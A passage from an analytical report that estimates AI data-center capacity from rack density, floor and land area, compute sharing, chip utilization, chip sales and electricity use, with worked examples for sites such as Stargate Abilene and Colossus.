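The figures for the H100 generation and the supercomputers come from *AI super-densification* (Bizo, 2025), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centers. Four of Nvidia's air-cooled DGX H100 servers, at 10.2 kW each, make up a 40 kW rack. GB200 racks produce too much heat for air cooling, so they use liquid cooling. Glenn K. Lockwood reports that the GB200 racks at Microsoft's Fairwater sites are rated at 140 kW each, in rows of 1,360 kW. One row draws nearly as much power as a room of 378 cabinets at ACC7.

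Nvidia's next racks will draw more power, though Bizo had only unofficial estimates of how much. Epoch AI's projection for Wisconsin implies 3.7 kW of IT power per GPU, which would put a Rubin rack's servers at about 230 kW if the rack also holds 72 GPUs. Bizo expects the first 1 MW racks before 2030 if current plans hold, in cabinets much wider than a standard rack. He also expects such racks to stay in a few specialized training sites, because most customers wouldn't gain enough from them to justify the cost. Ordinary racks will therefore probably keep drawing much less power than AI racks.

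### Four kinds of area

Reports use "size" for at least four different areas:

- Land area covers the whole site, including roads, substations, outdoor cooling equipment and empty ground.
- Building footprint is the ground that the buildings cover, which is what a satellite image shows.
- Gross floor area adds up the floors of every story, including offices and electrical rooms.
- Data-hall area counts only the rooms that hold the racks. Landlords also call it computer-room area.

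The four measures can differ a lot at the same site. Virginia Business' *REIT opens 446,000-square-foot data center in Ashburn* (2014) reports that each computer room at ACC7 has about 8,500 square feet. The 28 rooms total about 238,000 square feet, or 53% of the gross floor area. The building therefore has 0.175 MW per 1,000 square feet of data hall and 0.093 MW per 1,000 square feet of gross floor area.

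Data-hall area is easily confused with gross building area. Data Center Knowledge's *Dupont Fabros Signs Facebook To 7.5MW Lease* (2015) reported that Facebook leased 7.5 MW in close to 45,000 square feet of the ACC7 building. That is about the power and area of five computer rooms, so the lease must refer to data-hall area. Applying the lease's ratio of power to area to the building's 446,000 gross square feet would give 74 MW, but the whole building has 41.6 MW.

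Area figures can also be ambiguous for buildings with several stories. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* describes the Wisconsin Fairwater site as 315 acres of land with three buildings totaling 1.2 million square feet "under roofs". Lockwood reads this as floor space, but it could also mean footprint. The building with the GPUs has two stories, so if Microsoft meant footprint, the gross floor area is larger than 1.2 million square feet.

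### Megawatts per 1,000 square feet

A few sites have documented figures for both building area and IT power. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reports that Amazon's buildings at New Carlisle are each more than 200,000 square feet. Voltgrid News lists the floor areas that Galaxy registered with Texas regulators for its Helios campus.

| Site | IT power | Building area (sq ft) | MW per 1,000 sq ft | Source for area | Source for power |
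| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACC7, 2014 | 41.6 MW | 446,000 | 0.09 | Data Center Knowledge | Data Center Knowledge |
| Stargate Abilene, one building | 103 MW | 484,960 | 0.21 | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
| New Carlisle, one early building | 57 MW | over 200,000 | under 0.28 | DataCenterNews | Epoch AI |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase | 369 MW | 1,200,000 | 0.31 | Microsoft | Epoch AI |
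| Helios, Phase II (under construction) | 260 MW | 699,000 | 0.37 | Voltgrid News | Voltgrid News |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 785,000 | 0.43 | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |

The highest ratio is nearly five times the lowest. Even among the five AI sites, the highest is twice the lowest.

Some of the rows are uncertain:

- At New Carlisle, Cleanview's *AWS New Carlisle* lists a planned building with 230,000 square feet. If the early ones are the same size, their ratio is about 0.25.
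- At Fairwater, the area includes a storage building and a cooling plant, so the building with the GPUs has a higher ratio than the table shows. The power is also uncertain. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* gives 337.6 MW, which would lower the ratio to 0.28.
- At Helios, Galaxy is putting Phase II in two buildings but hasn't confirmed which ones. The table assumes two of the three registered buildings that have 349,594 square feet each. If one of the two is the smaller building of 199,124 square feet, the ratio rises to 0.47.

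Data centers with newer chips don't always have more power per square foot. Abilene has newer GPUs than most of those in Colossus 1, but about half the power per square foot. A likely reason is that racks take up different shares of the floor in the two buildings.

The ratio of IT power to floor area can also change while the building stays the same. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory, and Epoch AI estimates that its IT power was 35 MW in August 2024 and 340 MW in July 2025. The ratio rose from 0.04 to 0.43 as xAI filled the floor with GPUs, but an estimate based on area would not have changed.

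### Estimating an AI building from a cloud building

Suppose a forecaster in 2025 knew the floor area of a building at Abilene and used ACC7 as a guide to its power:

484,960 sq ft × 0.093 MW per 1,000 sq ft = 45 MW

The estimate of 45 MW is too low by a factor of 2.3, because the actual figure is 103 MW. At 2.09 kW per GPU, 45 MW would run about 22,000 GPUs, but the building was designed for up to 50,000. For Colossus 1, the same method gives 73 MW instead of 340 MW, which is too low by a factor of 4.6.

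Floor area can give a poor estimate of a data center's power even when another AI site is the guide. Colossus 1's ratio of power to floor area would put the Abilene building at 210 MW. This is twice the actual figure, a larger error than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI allows for most of its own estimates.

Rack density has grown much faster than power per square foot. A GB200 rack draws about 35 times as much power as a cabinet at ACC7, but the Abilene building has only 2.3 times ACC7's power per square foot, because racks take up very little of an AI building. ACC7 has room for about 10,600 cabinets, each 2 by 4 feet, which cover 19% of its gross floor area. About 700 GB200 racks hold 50,000 GPUs and, at half a square meter each, cover less than 1% of the Abilene building. The rest of the floor holds aisles, other racks, and the electrical and cooling equipment, which needs more space as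 power rises. Multiplying an old building's power by the increase in rack density would therefore give a far worse estimate than ignoring the increase. The result for Abilene would be about 1,600 MW.

### What floor area is still good for

Forecasters can use floor area to catch impossible power estimates. For example, Epoch AI's cooling model first gave 1.5 GW for Fairwater Wisconsin, which has 1.2 million square feet. That would be 1.25 MW per 1,000 square feet, nearly three times the ratio at Colossus 1. In late 2026, an estimate well above 0.5 MW per 1,000 square feet is a good reason to recheck the cooling equipment or the number of buildings. This threshold will rise as racks become denser, so forecasters should base it on recent buildings.

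Floor area also works for scaling capacity estimates between buildings of the same design. The plans for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana are an example. *Landry Says Investment 'A Game Changer for Our State'*, from the Office of the Governor of Louisiana, gives 4 million square feet for the original plan, which was for more than 2 GW. In July 2026 Meta expanded the plan to nearly 10 million square feet and 5 GW of IT capacity, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Both versions come to about 0.5 MW per 1,000 square feet.

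But the same owner can change its design. Baxtel, a trade directory, lists a plan Amazon revealed in November 2026 for three 220,000-square-foot buildings in Walla Walla County, Washington, with 300 MW in total. That is 100 MW per building, or about 83 MW of IT power if the 300 MW is facility power and peak PUE is 1.2. Amazon's early buildings at New Carlisle are about the same size and have 57 MW each.

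Sometimes floor area is the only figure available. Galaxy registered a new building, Helios 5, at its Helios site on 23 November 2026. The registration lists 349,594 square feet and a completion date of June 2028, but no megawatts. Based on the ratios at the AI sites in the table, the building would have roughly 75–150 MW of IT power. That range is too wide for estimating compute, but it is enough to show that the building won't be a 500 MW site.

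New construction is visible as a change in area well before there is any cooling equipment to count. In February 2026, the outlines of a site for 14 more buildings were taking shape at New Carlisle, and Epoch AI projects that these buildings will operate in March 2028. At Fairwater Wisconsin, Epoch AI noticed in images in May 2026 that grading for nine new buildings had replaced the grading for an earlier design, and it projects that the new buildings will start operating two years later.

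Land purchases can signal expansion even earlier. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had quietly bought about 1,400 acres next to Hyperion's 2,250, and people working on or around the site took this as preparation for a second phase. Meta announced the expansion five months later. The purchase did not show how large the expansion would be, because the land grew by 62%, which would have suggested a little over 3 GW, while the planned power grew 2.5-fold to 5 GW.

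### Land area

Land area attracts attention because the numbers are so large. In August 2025, President Trump held up a graphic at the White House comparing the size of Hyperion with Manhattan. Epoch AI (2025) reported that the largest AI campuses would soon be a fifth the size of Manhattan. It traced the cleared land in free satellite images and checked the result against blueprints and company statements, including substations next to a site but leaving out power plants farther away. It measured Hyperion at 11 square kilometers, Abilene at 3.5 and Colossus 1 at 0.39, compared with about 59 for Manhattan.

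Most of the land at these sites has no computers on it. Epoch AI estimates that the eight buildings at Abilene cover 10% of the site. Colossus 1's main building covers nearly 20% of its site, and Fairwater Wisconsin's 1.2 million square feet equal about 9% of its 315 acres. The share of land that buildings take up depends more on how much land the owner bought for later phases and whether the site has its own power plant than on the number of chips.

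Power per acre varies widely between sites. Colossus 1 has about 3.5 MW of IT power per acre, while Abilene has 0.94. Hyperion will cover more than 3,200 acres after its expansion, according to KPEL, a Louisiana radio station. The campus would have 11 GW at Colossus 1's ratio and 3 GW at Abilene's, while Meta plans 5 GW.

Even Hyperion's acreage is uncertain. Fortune's two figures for the campus add up to 3,650 acres, while ConstructConnect (2026) puts it at nearly 4,000. Before the expansion, Epoch AI measured the site at about 2,700 acres, although its official size was 2,250.

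A site's acreage doesn't show how far construction has progressed. In late 2026 Hyperion covered more than 30 times as much land as Colossus 1, but it wasn't among the five largest operating AI sites by power.

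## Working out how much is available for training

A forecaster who knows how many H100e a site has must still estimate how many of them one developer can use to train one model. Other companies may rent some of the chips, and the developer needs others for experiments and for serving customers. Chips also run far below their peak speed during training, and they can only share a training run if the network between them is good enough. Estimates of these deductions range from figures in stock-market filings to educated guesses.

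### Who uses the chips

SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, owns both Colossus sites in Memphis, but other companies will probably use most of the chips there by the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from October for $920 million a month, and the startup Reflection AI has a deal worth $150 million a month. Anthropic's share has since grown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which analyzes Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus, reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, probably in December.

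Outsiders don't know how many chips that money buys, but Google's price allows a rough estimate. If Google's GPUs are Blackwells, they are equivalent to about 278,000 H100e, and Google pays about $3,300 a month per H100e. At the same price, Anthropic would get about 940,000 H100e and Reflection about 45,000. The two sites had about 1.75 million H100e in late November, which would leave SpaceXAI with about 490,000, or 28%. This estimate could be far off, since prices vary between contracts and Colossus 2 is still growing. But counting every chip its parent owns as SpaceXAI's would probably overstate its compute by a factor of three or more.

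At other sites, outsiders know the tenants but not their shares. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft as the users of Fairwater Atlanta, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as the users of Lake Mariner, where the cloud company Fluidstack owns the chips. It lists no user for DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, the fifth-largest operating site by IT power at 473 MW.

Google and Meta own most of their chips, but their AI labs have to share them with the rest of the company. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025 went to Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that the AI lab Google DeepMind accounted for 35% of that half, mostly by running its Gemini models for business customers, and for 57% of the other half. That adds up to 46% of the total, with a plausible range of 32–67%. Meta Superintelligence Labs probably used about half of Meta's chips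 (33–81%), while most of the rest were used to choose posts and advertisements for Meta's social networks.

Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers at the end of 2025 show how much uncertainty this adds:

| Developer | Compute used | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million |
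| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million H100e | 0.59–0.79 million |

The ranges are widest for the two labs inside larger companies. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because it was the only user of its sites until May 2026. The five leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

The OpenAI estimate is also a test of power as a proxy for compute. OpenAI has disclosed that its compute drew 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI treated these figures as IT power and converted them to H100e using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. It then made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the rental price of GPUs. For the end of 2025, the spending method gave 1.64 million H100e, within 6% of the power-based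 estimate. For the end of 2024, it gave 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the 384,000 estimated from power.

Anthropic's figure has weaker support. It rests mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic at 1.4 GW, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain some of the difference. OpenAI also had an interest in how investors saw its rival.

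### Training, experiments and customers

The best evidence on what developers do with their compute comes from spending. Anthropic's prospectus gives its compute costs for all purposes and the part it spent on serving customers:

| Company and period | Compute spending | Serving customers | Research, training and internal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about 26% | about 74% |
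| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at most 44% | at least 52% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at most 27% | at least 66% |

The OpenAI rows are Epoch AI's estimates from press reports. The small remainder in the Anthropic rows is Tom's Hardware's estimate of what it cost to give people free access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

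The last column overstates how much compute Anthropic has for training, because it includes Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff, which is inference. Anthropic doesn't publish a finer split and describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The share of compute that went to customers was low partly because Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand. The numbers also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than in the first half of the year.

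Most research compute doesn't go into the runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million of $5 billion. Their estimates are 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. The rest of the spending went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and unreleased models.

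These are shares of spending. Final runs probably perform a larger share of operations, because experiments leave chips idle between jobs and while researchers fix bugs, whereas developers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy.

If about half of a company's compute goes to research and 10–23% of that to final runs, final runs get 5–11% of the total over a year. That share varies during the year. A developer can give a whole site to one run for three months and then use it for something else, so the yearly average is a poor guide to the largest run the site could do. A cluster's size is not a reliable guide to the size of a developer's runs either. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000.

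### Achieved speed and peak speed

In a real training run, chips fall short of peak speed because they wait for data from memory and from each other. Pilz and colleagues assumed 40% of peak, while Denain and Wu used 15–35% for the main part of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Their range is lower than Epoch AI normally assumes because the Chinese developers used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections.

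Reinforcement learning, a later part of training, uses much less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than the earlier part does. The model makes many attempts at a task, and training reinforces the successful ones. Producing the attempts is inference, which leaves much of that capacity unused. Denain and Wu give a utilization range of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, so this figure is especially uncertain. Average utilization over a whole run should fall as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning.

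A percentage of peak speed also depends on the number format. Denain and Wu measure against 16-bit peak speed unless the developer has said it trained with 8-bit numbers, which was the case for only one model in their sample. The H100e figure is based on 8-bit peak speed, which is about twice as high, so a run that achieves 30% of 16-bit peak achieves only about 15% of the H100e figure.

Power draw is another indication of how busy a site is, and it averages 60–80% of capacity at the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. Simply multiplying this figure by the share of peak speed would double-count some losses. A chip that is waiting for data still draws power, and a share of peak calculated from a run's total length already includes interruptions. The 60–80% figure is more useful for estimating a site's electricity use or how often its chips are idle between jobs.

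### Chips that can work together

In the usual way of training a large model, each group of chips processes a different batch of data and works out how the model should change. The groups then combine their results and update the model before any of them starts the next step, so one slow chip or connection delays every group.

Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center whether or not a network connects them, so a site's total can be larger than its largest group of connected GPUs. Abilene's developer, Crusoe, described a single network connecting the 50,000 GPUs in each building. OpenAI has since trained a model on more GPUs than one building holds, so at least two of the buildings can train a model together.

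Colossus 1 probably has enough chips for training but the wrong mix of them. It combines several types of Nvidia GPU, so in a training run the faster ones would have to wait for the slower ones at every step. Tom's Hardware cites a report by the investment firm Mirae Asset that SpaceXAI has moved all its main training to Colossus 2, which has only Blackwell GPUs. Anthropic seems to use Colossus 1 to serve customers. Techopedia quotes Anthropic executive Tom Brown as writing that "we'll be ramping up Claude inference on Colossus". Mixed hardware suits inference because separate copies of a model can run at different speeds. The site's 276,000 H100e can still help Anthropic's training indirectly, by freeing chips elsewhere that would otherwise serve customers.

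### A 90-day run at Abilene

Stargate Abilene is a good example because one developer, OpenAI, uses the whole site. In November 2026 Epoch AI put it at 1,019,000 H100e. If every chip ran at its 8-bit peak for 90 days, the total would be:

1,019,000 × 1.979×10^15 operations per second × 7,776,000 seconds = 1.6×10^28 operations

The largest training run with a published estimate is still Grok 4's, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5×10^26 operations on about 100,000 H100e. Running at one third of their peak 8-bit speed, that many chips would need 88 days. It is therefore plausible to assume that a frontier run uses chips at one third of peak for about three months, although Epoch AI may have made similar assumptions to get its estimate.

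OpenAI has since trained a larger model at Abilene. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's largest run so far used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI hasn't published the number of operations. If the run used 100,000 GB200 GPUs for 90 days at a third of peak, it took about 1.3×10^27 operations, or 2.6 times as many as Grok 4's training. The 90 days is a guess, but at that rate the run would have passed Grok 4's total after about 35 days.

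| 90 days of computing | Operations |
| --- | --- |
| All of Abilene at 8-bit peak | 1.6×10^28 |
| All of Abilene at one third of 8-bit peak | 5.2×10^27 |
| All of Abilene at 15–35% of 16-bit peak | 1.2–2.7×10^27 |
| 100,000 of its GPUs at one third of 8-bit peak | 1.3×10^27 |
| Grok 4 (estimated total, for comparison) | 5×10^26 |

On the middle assumption, the finished site could train a model with ten times Grok 4's compute, or about four times what GPT-6 Astra probably took. The 16-bit row shows that these multiples could be much lower. Total compute depends on run length as much as on speed. Epoch AI found that longer runs contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so 90 days may be too short for the next generation of models.

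OpenAI is also unlikely to give the whole site to one run. If it divided Abilene the way it has divided its spending, with half for research and 10% of that half for final runs, those runs would get about 1×10^27 operations in a year.

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* misreads the amount of hardware in the Astra run. It quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying the run used "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", and takes this to mean server racks. At 151 kW each, 100,000 racks would need about 15 GW, as much as all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database combined. Huang must have meant GPUs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

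Power figures also indicate that the largest training runs don't fill the available capacity. *Frontier training power draw* (Poleg) uses Epoch AI's data to track the power needed by the largest training run. The record was a little over 100 MW in August 2026, about 20 times GPT-3's in 2020. At 2.09 kW of IT power per GPU, the Astra run would have needed up to 209 MW, or perhaps 125–170 MW on average if it used 60–80% of capacity. Abilene had 824 MW by November.

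But Abilene was much smaller while OpenAI was training Astra. It had two buildings running until late May, with about 100,000 GPUs between them, and four over the summer. OpenAI used between half and all of the site for the run, depending on when it took place. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest AI supercomputers had ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, but that didn't hold here.

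### Training across several sites

A developer that outgrows its largest site could spread a training run over several. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across multiple data centers, though Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5×10^25 operations, a tenth of Grok 4's. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that a dedicated network would connect its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin so that they could work on the same training jobs. Together the two sites have about 1.2 million H100e, more than Abilene, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has announced a run that used all of that capacity.

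The amount of data the chips have to exchange at every step is a harder problem than the distance between the sites. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a signal crosses the 1,000 km or so between the two sites in about 5 milliseconds. Epoch AI adds that connections between sites create more points of failure. It also suggests that a single large site may be cheaper to build, since the company needs regulatory approval in only one place. The main argument for spreading a run out is that a company can use power wherever it is available, instead of waiting for gigawatts in one place.

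In late 2025, Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for two years. It estimated that training compute was growing 5-fold a year, so the largest run would need about 2.5 million H100e two years after Grok 4. It expected Fairwater Wisconsin to have twice as many. That schedule has slipped, and Epoch AI now projects that the site will be complete in the second quarter of 2028. Training has also grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. At 5-fold a year and the same run length, the largest run would have used about 650,000 H100e by September 2026, while Astra used about 250,000.

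Reinforcement learning should make it easier to spread training across data centers, because copies of the model can attempt tasks at different sites and send back only the results. If this becomes common, the size of the largest site will limit only the part of training in which all the chips have to stay synchronized.

### The largest site or the whole fleet

Forecasters disagree about which capacity figure matters most for AI progress. Epoch AI holds that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models. On this view, the largest site limits the size of training runs, and Astra is the best recent evidence of this. A run of the same length but five times as large as Astra's would need about 1.3 million H100e, which is more than Abilene has. OpenAI would have to train for longer, use a larger site or connect several sites.

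The alternative is to look at a company's total compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI's Josh You as saying that companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training recipes. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas similarly says that a company wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a large run. Grok 4 supports this view. Its developer trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

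Ranking companies by their largest site can give a different order than ranking them by total compute. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's largest site, New Carlisle, had 470,000 H100e, while OpenAI's Abilene site had 250,000. But OpenAI used nearly 50% more compute in total. New Carlisle provided about 40% of Anthropic's compute, while Abilene provided only about 15% of OpenAI's because OpenAI had spread its chips over many more sites.

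The largest site, with an allowance for connected ones, is the better starting point for estimating the largest model a company could train next. The evidence favors total compute for estimating the pace of progress, since about 80–90% of research spending goes to work other than final training runs, and experiments can run wherever there are free chips. The equation in *Agreements Have a Clock* also uses total compute. It contains a square root, so raising the share that goes to research from half (OpenAI's in 2025) to two thirds (about the minimum for Anthropic in early 2026) makes progress only about 15% faster. The uncertainty in a company's total compute matters more, since it is a factor of 1.4 or more in either direction for several of the five developers.

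## Adding up sites and checking the total

Forecasters can estimate the world's AI capacity from the sites they know, from the chips that manufacturers have sold, or from the electricity that data centers use. The three totals come in different units and leave out different things:

| Starting point | Total | Main omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known sites | 15.1 GW of IT power at 96 sites (November 2026) | Small, old and unknown sites |
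| Chip sales | about 40 million H100e (September 2026) | Whether the chips are running yet |
| Electricity | about 155 TWh in AI-focused data centers (2025) | Which chips used it, and often whether it was for AI |

### The known sites

The 96 sites on Epoch AI's list have 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, which implies an average peak PUE of 1.3. Another version of the list has 99 sites and 20.4 GW of facility power, so any total taken from the list should be dated.

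To judge how much its list of sites misses, Epoch AI compares the compute at those sites with its estimate, based on chip sales, of the compute of all AI chips deployed worldwide. On 3 December 2026, it estimated that the list covered 46% of the worldwide total, with a 90% interval of 30–79%.

The interval is wide because coverage is one uncertain number divided by another. Random errors in the IT power estimates partly cancel in a sum of 96 sites, but errors in shared assumptions, such as using one IT overhead for every type of chip, don't. The chip total is also uncertain, and most of its intervals span a factor of about two. Outsiders also don't know how many of the chips sold are already running.

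Dividing 15.1 GW by 0.46 gives an estimate of 33 GW for the world's IT power for AI. This estimate can't serve as a check on the chip total, because the 46% was calculated using that total. It is probably also too low, because the 46% is a share of compute rather than power, and the list mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, whose older chips need more power for the same compute.

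The site total alone is a minimum. Epoch AI thinks sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. If the missing 18 GW were all in 50 MW sites, there would be about 350 of them. That is plausible, since SemiAnalysis tracks more than 5,000 data centers.

Coverage is also weaker outside the United States, although Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad to make the list more balanced. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. They left China out of their chart of planned sites because they had too little information. Pilz and colleagues suspected that Chinese owners had become more secretive about their AI supercomputers, but concluded that this hadn't reduced the coverage of their own data.

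### The chips sold

Chip sales figures include chips at sites that satellite analysts have not found. Manufacturers rarely publish unit numbers, so Epoch AI estimates most of them from company accounts. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it starts with revenue from AI computing hardware, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits this among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each part by an estimated price per chip. For an H100 or its successor, the H200, it assumes a 2024 price of $25,000–32,000.

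Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, excluding sales to China. The Blackwell figure counts the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately, so it means 3 million GPUs. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, perhaps because the model assigns too much of the revenue to the older chips or assumes too high a price. Using Huang's counts would raise the world total by a little under 1 million H100e, or about 5%.

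The evidence for other manufacturers is weaker:

- For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides it by a price built up from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin.
- For Amazon, it now relies mainly on a figure that Amazon disclosed for Trainium2. Its earlier method, which You, Somala and Edelman (2025) describe in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, started from the 1.3 million Trainium2 chips that Epoch AI expected at two Amazon campuses by January 2026. They assumed that these were about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gave 2.5 million.
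- For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates, which for 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). You and colleagues used a figure close to the higher one, or 530,000 H100e. Even if that were four times too high, the world total would fall by only about 2%.

The site and chip totals can rely on the same evidence, as they did under the old Amazon method. If Epoch AI had misjudged the two campuses, both totals would have been wrong in the same direction. The site total also depends on chip sales, which Epoch AI uses to guess which chips are in many of its sites.

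According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025 and about 20 million by the end of December, which implies sales of about 4 million in the last quarter. Quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter. At that rate, manufacturers would have sold roughly 5, 6 and 8 million in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the total to about 39 million H100e by the end of September.

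A second calculation gives a similar answer. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that total 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and 2.6 times 16 million is about 42 million. Both calculations start from rounded figures, so the total can't be stated more precisely than "about 40 million". Broadcom's TPU shipments of 2 million H100e in the third quarter would be about 25% of the new compute, which is consistent with Google's share of the existing stock.

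### Why January 2026 produced both 10 GW and 30 GW

In January 2026 Epoch AI published two power figures for nearly the same chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported more than 15 million H100 equivalents, which would draw "over 10 GW". A second release gave about 30 GW and compared it with New York State's peak demand of 31 GW.

Most of the difference is overhead. The 10 GW is the rated power of the chips alone. For the 30 GW, Epoch AI multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to include servers, networks, cooling and electrical losses.

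But 2.5 times 10 GW is only 25 GW. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different dates of the two figures. The 30 GW covers chips sold up to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI extrapolated part of the last quarter from earlier growth. The 15 million H100e in the other release is close to Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of September. Dividing 30 GW by 2.5 gives 12 GW of chips, and an increase from a little over 10 GW to 12 GW is reasonable for three months in which compute rose by a quarter and the new chips were more efficient.

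The same chips can therefore have three power figures, all of them correct:

| What the figure covers, end of 2025 | Factor | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips alone | 1 | 12 GW |
| IT power | 1.74 | 21 GW |
| Facility power | 2.5 | 30 GW |

The 2.5 multiplier is an assumption that Epoch AI took from Nvidia's GB200 servers, and it corresponds to a peak PUE of about 1.4. At the 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers, the same servers need only 2.1 times the power of their chips, and the 12 GW of chips would need 25 GW. H100 servers have more overhead, which raises the estimate again.

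By late 2026, the 20 million H100e added since December would need about 17 GW of IT power at the GB200's 1,210 H100e per megawatt. World IT power would then be roughly 38 GW, or about 50 GW of facility power at the known sites' average ratio of 1.3. The 96 sites would have about 40% of the total power, slightly less than their 46% share of the compute.

Older published totals are harder to reconcile. Huq (2025), writing for S&P Global, reported an August 2025 estimate from the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI of 5 GW for AI in the United States. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If that share applies to the chips that Epoch AI now thinks were running at the start of 2025, the US chips needed more than 7 GW of facility power, so the 5 GW estimate was either too low or covered less than whole facilities. RAND's projection of about 21 GW worldwide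 in 2025, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats, was more accurate.

### From chips to a year's electricity

Electricity data provides a check on the total that doesn't depend on finding individual buildings. Of the 485 TWh that the IEA estimates for all data centers in 2025, AI-focused ones used 155 TWh and others 330 TWh, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

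If 30 GW of facilities ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year, they would use 263 TWh, or 1.7 times the IEA's figure for AI. This gap doesn't necessarily mean the two figures conflict, because many of the chips weren't running yet and the rest didn't draw full power all the time.

The calculation requires the capacity running at the start and end of 2025. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, the chips running at the start of the year were those sold by September 2024. Their rated power, summed from Epoch AI's quarterly sales table, was 4.1 GW. Under the same assumption, the chips running at the end of the year were those sold by September 2025, which total about 10 GW.

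| Step | Start of 2025 | End of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated power of running chips | 4.1 GW | 10 GW |
| Facility power (2.5 times as much) | 10 GW | 25 GW |
| Average facility power over the year | 17 GW | (same) |
| Electricity at 100% of capacity | 149 TWh | (same) |
| Electricity at 60–80% of capacity | 89–119 TWh | (same) |

Capacity averaged 17 GW over the year, slightly below the midpoint, because it grew exponentially and was at lower levels for more of the year. Large AI sites usually fall in the 60–80% range.

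The result is about 105 TWh, roughly two thirds of the IEA's 155 TWh. Heavier chip use alone can't explain the gap, since running at 100% of capacity would give only 149 TWh. The chip total could be too low, as its uncertainty is easily large enough to explain the gap. The lag could also be shorter than a quarter, which would raise the average capacity.

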